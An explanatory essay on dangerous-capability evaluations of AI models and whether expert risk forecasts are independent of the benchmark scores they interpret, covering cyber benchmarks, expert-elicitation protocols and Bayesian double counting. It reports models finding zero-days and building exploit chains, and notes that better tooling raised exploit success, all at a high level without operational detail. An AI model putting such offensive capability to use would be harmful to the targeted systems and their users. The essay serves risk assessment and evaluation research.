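# Whether expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are independent of the test results they interpret

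## What is being forecast, and what would independence mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or helping a novice to make a pathogen. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. General-purpose models acquire abilities in training that their developers neither sought nor foresaw, so someone has to look for the harmful ones, and the findings should inform decisions about training, release and security. AI companies and government institutes now run these evaluations routinely. The evaluations produce scores, but a score is not a probability that anyone will come to harm. People ask experts to estimate that probability, and most of these experts have already seen the scores. Their estimates may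 add information to the scores or only restate them, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on both.

### From a benchmark to a threshold

The steps from test to verdict are easiest to follow in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two cybersecurity capability thresholds, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator fixes in advance and at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

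Evaluators cannot test for that directly, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of developing attacks from publicly known flaws. Because those flaws may have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second set of tasks from 20 more recent serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. Experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the host machine once someone opened a web page. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical.

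The conclusion is reasonable, but the scores alone do not establish it. The definition mentions *many* hardened systems, but the published examples concern a browser and an operating system. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges this gap by describing the automated tests as measuring "proxies". For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that a model *may* have reached the capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then uses "holistic judgment" to assess whether it has, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

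### Why the scores do not speak for themselves

A proxy can overstate or understate a danger. The results in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* may overstate it. The institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Epoch AI describes how people who looked at the public evidence on the model came to opposite views. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify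 an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

Scores can also be too low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in one benchmark. (A buffer overflow is a common programming error that lets an attacker write into memory.) When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. So although a success proves that a model has an ability, a failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart argue in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), that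 failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy.

### Three questions put to experts

People who estimate AI risk answer at least three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One kind of forecast, a score forecast, predicts when a model will reach a given test result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made one using a statistical model rather than a panel of experts. They fitted a straight line to predict a model's rating in a public chatbot contest from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. For Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, they predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with more elaborate ones. *Section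 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already out by January 2026. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks and its own set-up. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem.

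The AI Security Institute's own trend estimates have also underestimated progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months and shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026, but two new models then substantially exceeded the faster trend. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart had objected that forecasts of future capabilities had no track record. There is now a short one, and these misses give little reason to trust forecasts that extend a smooth curve.

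A second question is what risk would follow if a model reached the result. The answer is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome assuming a stated result occurs. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular Cybench task was the hardest one a model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group would then be to succeed in creating malware with its help. The researchers supplied a baseline of 25% for a group without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The increase over the baseline is the *uplift*. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely, so the figures are best read as a trial of the method.

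Experts can answer before any real model has the supposed score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) later applies their answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. The paper's simplest method counts the five untested tasks as failures, which gives 20 out of 42, or 48% (the paper counts 42 tasks where others count 40). The method then assumes that the model can solve the easiest 48% of the list, and uses what the experts said about a model able to solve the hardest task in that portion.

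The remaining question is whether a tested model has crossed a threshold. The answer is a threshold judgement, such as OpenAI's verdict on Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. After more testing, it said that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's statements in December 2025 show how a forecast of test scores can slide into a forecast of capability. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise that August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected its upcoming models to continue that trend, which is a forecast of scores. It also said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning, for example, that it could build working zero-day attacks on well-defended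 systems. This is a sensible precaution, but the score trend alone doesn't support the inference that models will reach that level. That would take a further premise about what capture-the-flag scores reveal.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

H is the claim that a model has the capability in question, and D is a test result. The prior is the probability of H before taking D into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The prior should reflect everything the expert knew before seeing D, including the scores of earlier models.

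The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of D is the number of times more probable the result is if H is true than if H is false, and Bayes' rule says

posterior odds = prior odds × P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose that a capable model would be eight times as likely as an incapable one to get a certain score. Odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability of H rises from 20% to about 67%. (The figures are invented.)

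How impressive a score looks is therefore no guide to its worth as evidence. What counts is how often a model *without* the capability would get it too. If Astra might have memorised the answers to ExploitBench, then a weaker model might have done so as well, and the likelihood ratio of a perfect score sinks towards 1, at which point it leaves the odds where they were. OpenAI's fresh set of vulnerabilities was a way of pushing the ratio up again. Cybench has lost its force for a related reason. According to *Section 3*, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every task at the first attempt, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models. (AI World has Opus 4.6 at about 100% only when it was allowed thirty attempts. The two accounts conflict, which is a reminder to settle what D is before weighing it.)

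### Conditional independence

An expert's judgement, J, can itself be evidence about H. If an expert knows the subject, high estimates from that person will be more common when the capability is present than when it is absent, and so J has a likelihood ratio of its own. It is tempting to multiply the odds by the ratio for D and then by the ratio for J. That is correct if the two are conditionally independent:

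P(J | D, H) = P(J | H)

and likewise with "not H" in place of H. In words, once the truth of the claim is fixed, the result and the judgement reveal nothing more about each other.

J and D can be related and still meet the condition. A blood test and an X-ray for the same disease will agree more often than chance because sick patients tend to test positive on both, and two good sources should agree for this reason. But among sick patients, if the two tests err for unrelated reasons, a positive blood test makes a positive X-ray no more or less likely.

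When the condition fails, the correct formula for the combined likelihood ratio is

P(D | H) / P(D | not H) × P(J | D, H) / P(J | D, not H)

The second fraction measures what the judgement adds for someone who already knows the result. If an expert only converts scores into probabilities by a fixed rule, anyone who knows D can work out J whether H is true or false, so the fraction equals 1 and the judgement adds nothing. Most real experts have read the score but also know something the test left out, such as how criminal groups work or how companies defend themselves. For them, the fraction will usually lie between 1 and the ratio J would have had if they had never seen the score. Ignoring this leads to double counting, because the reader updates on a result that the stated probability already reflects.

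Hiding the result from the expert does not guarantee that the equation holds either. H is a yes-or-no claim about whether a model is past the threshold, but models past it can differ widely in ability. The strongest will tend both to score higher and to impress an expert who has never seen the score. Shared blind spots have the same effect. If an expert forms a view by watching a model attack a simulated network without defenders, and the benchmark has no defenders either, both can be wrong for the same reason. These points follow from probability theory alone, but finding out how large the effects are in practice requires experiments.

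### Other things that people call independence

In discussions of AI policy, "independence" usually means freedom from the developer's influence. Shevlane and colleagues use it this way when they call for independent, external auditors of AI models, as does OpenAI when it provides for independent expert opinion on the evidence that goes to its Safety Advisory Group. Even an expert with no stake in the company is still responding to the test results, because those are what the expert has been asked about. Conversely, an employee of the developer who writes down a probability before the tests begin could satisfy the equation, even if working there biases the forecast in other ways.

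Independence between experts is a separate question. Ten specialists who never speak to one another may all have read the same published report on a model. Averaging their answers cancels out their individual quirks but not what they all took from the report, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

Independence is also different from insensitivity to evidence. An expert who answers 30% whatever the test results satisfies the equation, because the answer never changes. But that answer would also be the same whether or not the forecast event were going to happen, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is useless. Satisfying the equation justifies counting a judgement separately but does not show that the judgement is any good.

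### Where independence is needed

An informed forecast should respond to evidence. An expert who learns that a model has exploited 20 new vulnerabilities should have a reason for keeping last month's estimate. But once the estimate reflects that result, it is a mistake to adjust it again for the same result, or to present the two as separate evidence for one conclusion.

Conditional independence does not matter for a score forecast, because the forecast is about the result itself. The forecaster may use earlier results but must not have seen the one being forecast. A conditional forecast is meant to depend on the result it supposes. If the experts in the Cybench study had given the same answer for every task, users would have had no reason to look up the answer that matched a model's real result. Users should enter the real score only once, when they look up the matching forecast.

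Independence matters only for the threshold judgement, and only when someone treats that judgement as further evidence alongside the test scores. If an expert's probability is a final posterior that already accounts for the scores and all other evidence, it need not be independent, and a reader should not adjust it for the scores again. It also helps to distinguish experts' observations from their opinions. The browser attack that Astra built in the expert-led assessment was a new observation, so a reader may weigh it alongside the ExploitBench score, with some allowance for overlap between the two tests. An assessor's opinion that Astra is Critical would not be independent evidence if the assessor had considered the ExploitBench score when forming it.

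## How are experts asked to turn test results into probabilities?

Researchers have little data for estimating the chance that a criminal group with a particular AI model will succeed in making malware, because criminals do not publish their failed attempts and researchers can hardly recruit them for experiments. The nuclear industry has a similar shortage of data, since serious accidents are rare, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Researchers who want to attach probabilities of harm to AI test scores have borrowed this procedure. Its details determine what the experts know when they answer and whose opinions they have heard.

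### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds. A facilitator asks each expert the question separately, collects their answers and reasons, and sends everyone a summary. The experts then revise their estimates in response, and the facilitator can repeat the cycle until the answers stop changing much. Because all the experts commit to a number before hearing anyone else's, the most senior or talkative person has less influence on the group's estimate.

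The studies described below use the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a modified Delphi method. Each expert first studies the material and records a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a moderator. Afterwards, each makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, make the experts examine their reasoning and let them share evidence. Murray and colleagues stress that it is not meant to produce a consensus.

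In the full version of the protocol, an expert gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. For example, an expert might give a range of 20% to 50%, a best guess of 35%, and 80% confidence in the range. People asked for a range they are 90% sure contains the truth tend to make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is supposed to reduce this error.

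In the first round, the protocol offers some protection against experts copying each other. By the second round they have heard the same arguments, so their final answers are no longer independent of one another. The protocol doesn't prevent dependence on test results, and isn't designed to, because the experts investigate the benchmark itself in the first step.

### The Cybench pilot

By 2024, Google DeepMind had brought forecasters into its evaluation work. In a paper by Phuong and colleagues, they predicted what language models would be able to do and how this would affect society. As Murray and colleagues point out, the paper measured the effect on society only indirectly, by the likelihood that AI would feature among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. Such a poll could show more worry without any increase in harm, or miss harm that the public hadn't noticed. The forecasts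 could count as evidence separate from a company's evaluations only if the forecasters hadn't seen the results when they made them.

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted a probability closer to the harm. In their scenario, a cybercrime group attacks a company in the S&P 500. The group sends targeted phishing emails, gets into the company's systems, installs malware, moves through the network and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers divided this into six components: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage. The pilot covered only one component, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. The researchers asked experts to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full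 access to the model's abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by having a copy of the model.

The researchers linked the estimates to test results through Cybench, where each task has a "first-solve time", the time the fastest human team needed to complete it. They picked five tasks that resembled an attacker's work and covered most of the range of difficulty. The easiest, with a first-solve time of 7 minutes, is to take apart a malicious script and find two hidden pieces of text. The hardest, which took the fastest team 330 minutes, is to run commands on a server despite a firewall that blocks almost every useful character. Only four Cybench tasks have longer times. For each of the five tasks, the experts estimated the group's chance of success, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". The baseline of 25% without AI came from professional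 forecasters in another study.

The online workshop lasted two hours. The researchers split the experts into two groups, A and B, and separated colleagues from the same organisation. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down a first estimate with a short reason, five to see the others' figures and discuss them, and two and a half to enter a final estimate. The researchers acknowledge that 15 minutes is very little time for a hard question.

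It was also a small panel. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, two of those could not attend, and two more had to leave after the first hour. Seven answered everything, but the researchers then removed two of them because they had misunderstood the question. The published answers therefore come from seven people for the first two tasks and from only five for the other three, three in group A and two in group B. Averaging their final answers gives the following:

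| Hardest task the model can solve | First-solve time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the answers to read off a probability for any first-solve time. The best models at the time fell near the left end of the curve, where first-solve times are short. In a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first-solve times up to 32 minutes, and very few of the longer tasks. The estimate of 30–35% for the models of that time comes from this part of the curve.

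None of the five final answers to the hardest task falls within the range of 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Both members of Group B said 38%, while the three members of Group A said 70%, 70% and 75%. The average of 58% is a fair compromise between the groups, but it doesn't represent any panelist's view.

The groups disagreed about what success on a capture-the-flag task is evidence of. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the hard tasks would help them greatly. The prevailing view in group B was that these tasks are tidy and isolated, whereas making real malware means handling many connected problems at once, and that few people know how to get good work out of a model. In the terms of the previous section, the groups assigned different likelihood ratios to the same result. More testing of the same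 sort would not have resolved their disagreement, and Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help.

The experts' published first estimates suggest that discussion changed their answers, sometimes by a lot. One member of group B began at 75% for the easiest task and ended at 30%. On the fourth task, a member of group A started at 40%, saw colleagues at 55% and 60%, and finished at 55%. Another member of group B wrote, on the last task, that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. After the first task, even the "private" first estimates came from people who had already heard how their group approached the problem. With so few people, we can't tell whether the groups differed because they began with different sorts of expert or because discussion moved them apart.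 Either way, three answers of 70% or more from one room are much weaker evidence than three from people who had never spoken.

The panel also had trouble with the question. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were with language models, and how long they had. Some assumed that "can solve" meant reliably, others that it meant once in several attempts. A few doubted that the time a human team needs is a good measure of difficulty, since a task may take hours because it is tedious or because it depends on one obscure fact.

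Anthropic reports that its best models can now solve every task in the benchmark. The experts in the pilot treated such models as a distant hypothetical, and they disagreed most about the estimate for that case.

### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 the same organisation published a fuller procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

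1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make no real use of AI, from historical data, and have an expert review the figures. (In one check, the researchers planted false figures to see whether the reviewer would object.)
4. Pick an indicator for each factor, in practice a benchmark, and put its tasks in order of difficulty.
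5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a given task were the hardest that the model could solve.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution for the harm expected in a year.

The model behind the last step is a multiplication:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product. If an attack has stages 1 to n, and all of them must work, then

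P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stages 1 to n − 1)

so the experts estimate each stage on the supposition that the attacker has got that far. Without this instruction they might mark down a late stage because so few attacks reach it, and the multiplication would then count the early failures twice.

The wording of the key question has also improved. "Can solve" now means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten, both on the named task and on easier ones, and usually fails on anything harder. The organisers tell experts to infer what else such a model could probably do, rather than dwell on the particular skill a task requires. They give the experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases, and some practice in making calibrated estimates. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, question the experts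 about their reasons during the discussion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion paper, reports how SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method. They built nine scenarios but had the resources for a human panel on only one, and used language models in place of experts for the rest. In the human panel's scenario, about ten experienced criminals with roughly a million dollars break into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert was asked to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. They did this in two rounds, with an online discussion in between. To limit the work, the researchers left out factors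 already at 85% or more without AI, which had little room for uplift.

The panel expected models that could solve harder tasks to cause more damage, but it was less certain about its estimates for those models. The experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100% and so limit how far people can disagree. Their disagreement about the quantities grew as the tasks got harder, possibly because nobody had yet seen models that could do the harder tasks.

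Half of the method's evidence now came from a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of real flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Estimates tied to BountyBench rose more steeply with task difficulty than those tied to Cybench. The experts may have found real flaws more informative than puzzles, or the chosen BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. The researchers do not claim to know which explanation is right.

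They also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the width of the stated ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group average. An expert who gives wide ranges when far from the average, and narrow ones otherwise, scores near 1. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. The score does not measure accuracy. If all nine experts had read too much into the same benchmark, they would have agreed closely, given narrow ranges and scored well, even though they were all wrong.

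Experts did not always use the information they were given. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for that factor, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. That expert may have been careless, or may have concluded that the benchmark has no bearing on the factor, which would make the answer a good one.

The researchers combine opinions in a way that would have suited the pilot. A computer runs through the scenario many times, each time taking all the factors from one randomly chosen expert. If the experts fall into two camps, the results cluster around both views instead of around an average that neither camp holds. This method also keeps each expert's errors together in the same run. In an invented example, an expert misreads one benchmark score and so sets each of ten factors 10% too high. When the factors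 are multiplied, the total is about 2.6 times too high, since 1.1 to the tenth power is 2.59. The researchers ask readers to treat their totals as illustrations, not forecasts.

Even good estimates can be hard to apply to real models, because the experts consider a model that solves everything up to a certain task and little beyond it, and real models are less orderly. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI system that found five of the flaws. The researchers had ranked the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest), and those five ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert this result into a single level, they added up the ranks, which gave 113, and worked out how many tasks a model could solve in order before the sum of their ranks exceeded that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so they treated the system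 as one whose hardest solved task is number 14. The system had actually failed twelve of the first fourteen tasks and solved three that were far harder. Its estimated risk is therefore based on the experts' judgments about a hypothetical model with a different pattern of results.

The human panel had not considered task 14, so the researchers substituted the nearest easier task it had considered. They rank this substitute 13th in their explanation but 16th in their table. If the table is correct, the substitute was harder than task 14, and the human panel's figures for "current" AI are somewhat too high.

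### Does a hypothetical question keep known results out?

Asking experts about an imaginary model can help keep their forecasts independent of test results, but only if their answers don't already reflect what they know about real models and their scores. The experts judge what would follow if some model could do a certain thing, rather than whether Claude or GPT is dangerous. The real model's score is used only afterwards.

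In the pilot, a member of group A who was considering the 7-minute task noted that existing models were already past this level and added, "if this were substantial uplift I would expect to perhaps see some effects". The expert reasoned that the uplift was probably small because the world had not changed much, and put the chance of success at 27%, just above the baseline.

An expert who knows that criminals have had such models for a while, and that no wave of new malware has followed, should use that knowledge. But the expert's answer then reflects a known test result and what happened afterwards, rather than a judgement about an imaginary model. A reader who lowers the estimate further because attacks have not increased would be counting the same observation twice.

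An absence of visible effects in the real world is also weak evidence about a scenario without practical obstacles. The experts had to assume that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities, whereas real criminals may have had to contend with safeguards, been slow to adopt the tools, or used them without anyone finding out.

It is hard to say how much this affected the number. All seven final answers for the task were between 25.5% and 30%, and nobody else mentioned existing models in writing. Either the others had the same thought and did not record it, or the task looked so easy that the thought made no difference. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison group that did not know how real models had performed, and the pilot had none.

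The baseline is a second way for outside information to enter the experts' answers. Several answers look like small adjustments to the 25% that the organisers had supplied. Two experts gave 25.5% on the first task, and another initially gave 25.1% on the second. The experts were following instructions when they used the baseline, but their answers therefore contain less separate judgement than seven sets of figures might suggest. The experts mainly contributed the size of the increase, and if the forecasters who produced the 25% were wrong, all the pilot's answers are wrong in the same direction.

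The experts saw the tasks in order from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. One wrote of the last task that they would "grade it a bit higher than the previous one". Some increase is logical, because a model that can do a task that takes a human team 330 minutes is assumed to be able to do all the easier ones too, so it should never be less useful to a criminal than a model that stops at 123 minutes. But the order gave no indication of how large each increase should be, and it may have led experts to raise their estimates out of habit instead of judging each task.

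Two members of group A, however, lowered their final answers between the second and third tasks, one from 45% to 40% and the other from 35% to 32%. The first explained that the third task seemed more tedious than creative, and that a model able to do the second would be more useful for malware. This breaks the rules of the question, under which a model that can do the third task can also do the second, but it does show that the expert was considering the tasks and not just raising the estimate each time. In the later cyber study, the human experts could see all five task descriptions together, and the researchers suspect that this, too, encouraged steadily rising answers. Shuffling the tasks, or giving each expert only one or two, would show how much of the rise comes from the way the tasks are presented.

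The improved wording in the methodology paper makes dependence on known models more likely. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer the broader abilities of a model that can solve a given task. This is sensible, since a criminal would need a model that can do more than solve puzzles. But experts can base that inference only on the real models they know, in which skill at capture-the-flag tasks has come along with certain other skills. That combination may change. Developers might train a model hard on security puzzles and leave it mediocre at everything else, or produce one that is excellent at long, messy projects and only slightly better at puzzles. An estimate from early 2025 therefore reflects the combination of skills that experts had seen in models by then.

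The hypothetical form worked as intended on the harder tasks. At the time of the pilot, no model could reliably solve the tasks that had taken human teams 244 and 330 minutes, so the experts had no results to remember. Their written reasons concern the tasks and the human attackers they had in mind. One expert said that they could not have done the fourth task in four hours. Another recalled how much trouble good attackers take to avoid firewalls like the one in the fifth. These answers are genuine conditional forecasts, made before any model met the condition, although they still depend on the supplied baseline and the group discussion.

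The results could not influence the pilot's estimates because they did not exist yet. If someone repeated the pilot today, the experts would know that Mythos Preview has solved the whole benchmark. They would probably also know about its simulated attack on a corporate network and the programme that Anthropic set up in response. Asking them to imagine a model that can solve the hardest Cybench task would amount to asking what they think of Mythos Preview. The old estimates came from five people who had 15 minutes for each task, but those for the top of the scale therefore have a kind of independence that new estimates cannot easily recover.

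This also means that models saturate benchmarks faster than researchers can replace them in the method. Murray and colleagues require an indicator on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Cybench met this condition in autumn 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a little over half of its tasks, but within about half a year it no longer did. The method assigns the same Cybench-based estimates to every model with a perfect score, however much the models differ in other ways.

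### Many narrow questions or one direct one?

A simpler approach would be to show experts a real model, tell them everything known about it, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. This would avoid splitting an attack into ten factors and tying each to a benchmark.

The case for this is strongest when experts know far more than the scores. Someone who has watched a model break into a simulated network has learned things that a position on a list of Cybench tasks can't convey. If asked about a model whose hardest solved task is number 34 on that list, they can use this knowledge only by letting it influence their estimate without saying so.

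A direct question also lets experts consider factors that the multiplication omits. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them. If losses mount, firms will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and the easiest victims will already have been robbed. Any of these could change the total severalfold. The methodology paper states that it does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, and the cyber study holds defences fixed while attackers improve, so experts can answer every narrow question perfectly and still not believe the resulting total.

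However, estimating total damage as a single number requires an expert to imagine a great deal. The pilot's experts interpreted even a narrow question in different ways, and with a broad one they might all picture different attackers, victims and defences without anyone noticing. Narrow questions make it easier to agree on what is being asked, so any remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements. They also show where the risk comes from. A forecast that AI will help criminals more with breaking in than with moving around afterwards may be much more useful to a defender than a forecast of a billion dollars in losses.

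Agreement on the parts can mislead, though, because experts who agree about every factor can still disagree about the total if they would combine the factors differently. In the SaferAI method, the organisers have already decided how the factors combine. The total may therefore look less disputed than it is, because the experts had no chance to dispute the most important step. There is also a case for broad questions, which bring a variety of scenarios to mind. That variety reflects real uncertainty about the future, and an average over many people's scenarios may be better than a precise answer about one.

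Murray and colleagues recognise the trade-off. They split a factor only until an expert could reasonably estimate it, and they avoid splitting where choosing particular sub-steps would introduce more error than letting the expert consider all the possibilities at once. Nobody has yet used both approaches on the same AI system and compared the results with what happened. Until someone does, it makes sense to ask experts for both a direct estimate and the separate estimates that are multiplied together. A large gap between the direct estimate and the product would indicate that the model of the attack omits something, or that the experts' overall impression is based more on headlines than on their own view of the details.

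The choice between direct and narrow conditional estimates also affects where test scores enter the reasoning. An expert's direct estimate of a known model's risk is a posterior, so it already includes the model's scores. Narrow conditional estimates let the score be added as a separate input, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect. However, an expert who remembers the score may have already factored it into those estimates without saying so.

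## What goes wrong when the same result is counted twice?

Suppose that an analyst gives a new AI model a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. Then a test result arrives that is six times likelier if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, and the probability to 40%. (These figures are invented, as are all the variations on them below.)

Now suppose the analyst asks an expert before doing the calculation. The expert also started from 10%, has read the result and now says 40%. The analyst takes this as a prior and updates it on the same result, which moves the odds from 2:3 to 12:3 and the probability to 80%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but the probability should still be 40%, because the expert's estimate already included the result.

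The second update was worthless because the result was already known. Once a person knows that a model got a certain score, the probability of that score is 1 whether or not the model has the capability, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) proves that a second use of the same data adds no information and leaves the posterior unchanged. AI experts are in much the same position as the researchers the paper describes, who cannot run experiments, have lived through the events they study, and can hardly avoid using the same data more than once.

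### When the expert has absorbed part of the evidence

Experts do not always give a result its full weight. They may have skimmed the report, or distrust the benchmark. The natural scale for measuring how much they have taken in is the logarithm of the odds, because on that scale separate pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. Half of the evidence in a likelihood ratio of 6 is then a ratio of √6, or about 2.45. In general, if the expert has absorbed a share *a* of the evidence and the analyst adds the whole of it again,

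analyst's odds = original odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + a)

| Share the expert absorbed | Expert says | Analyst concludes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| A quarter | 15% | 51% |
| Half | 21% | 62% |
| Three quarters | 30% | 72% |
| All | 40% | 80% |

The right answer is 40% in every row. The analyst's error is largest for the expert who read the result most carefully and reported its implications most faithfully.

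The analyst can't tell from an estimate of 21% alone which row of the table it belongs in, or whether it belongs there at all. Another expert who has never heard of the result might also say 21%, based on long experience of how attackers work, for example. If that experience is separate evidence, the analyst should update on the result, and 62% is correct. Two estimates of 21% can therefore need different treatment, so the analyst has to find out how each expert arrived at theirs.

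### Five experts and one result

Panels make the error much worse. Suppose that five experts all started at 10%, read the same result and now say 40%. Moving from 10% to 40% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, so an analyst who treats each opinion as a separate source multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by 6 five times. That gives odds of 864 to 1, or 99.9%. If the analyst also counts the result itself, the odds rise to 5,184 to 1. The right answer is still 40%, because all five experts were responding to the same piece of evidence.

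A reader who sees an alarming test score, and becomes more confident each time they learn that a specialist is alarmed by it, is counting the same result repeatedly. Few committees explicitly multiply likelihood ratios, but this is an informal version of multiplying them as if each came from independent evidence.

When all the experts here say 40%, the reader should say 40% too, but only because the experts had nothing but the result to go on. Clemen and Winkler used weather forecasts to examine the unanimity principle, the rule that a forecast shared by every expert should be adopted, in *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives an example in which the experts have different information. One doctor sees only a patient's MRI scan, another sees only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient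 is healthy at 90%. Someone who had seen both would be more confident than either doctor. If half of such patients are healthy to begin with, and the two tests err independently, the combined figure is about 99%. If both doctors had read the same scan, the figure would have stayed at 90%.

The combined estimate also depends on the starting point. If 95% of such patients are healthy, each doctor's estimate of 90% is mildly bad news, and combining the two lowers the chance that the patient is healthy to 81%. Agreement among AI experts is likewise hard to interpret without knowing what they thought before they saw any evidence.

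### How many experts is a panel worth?

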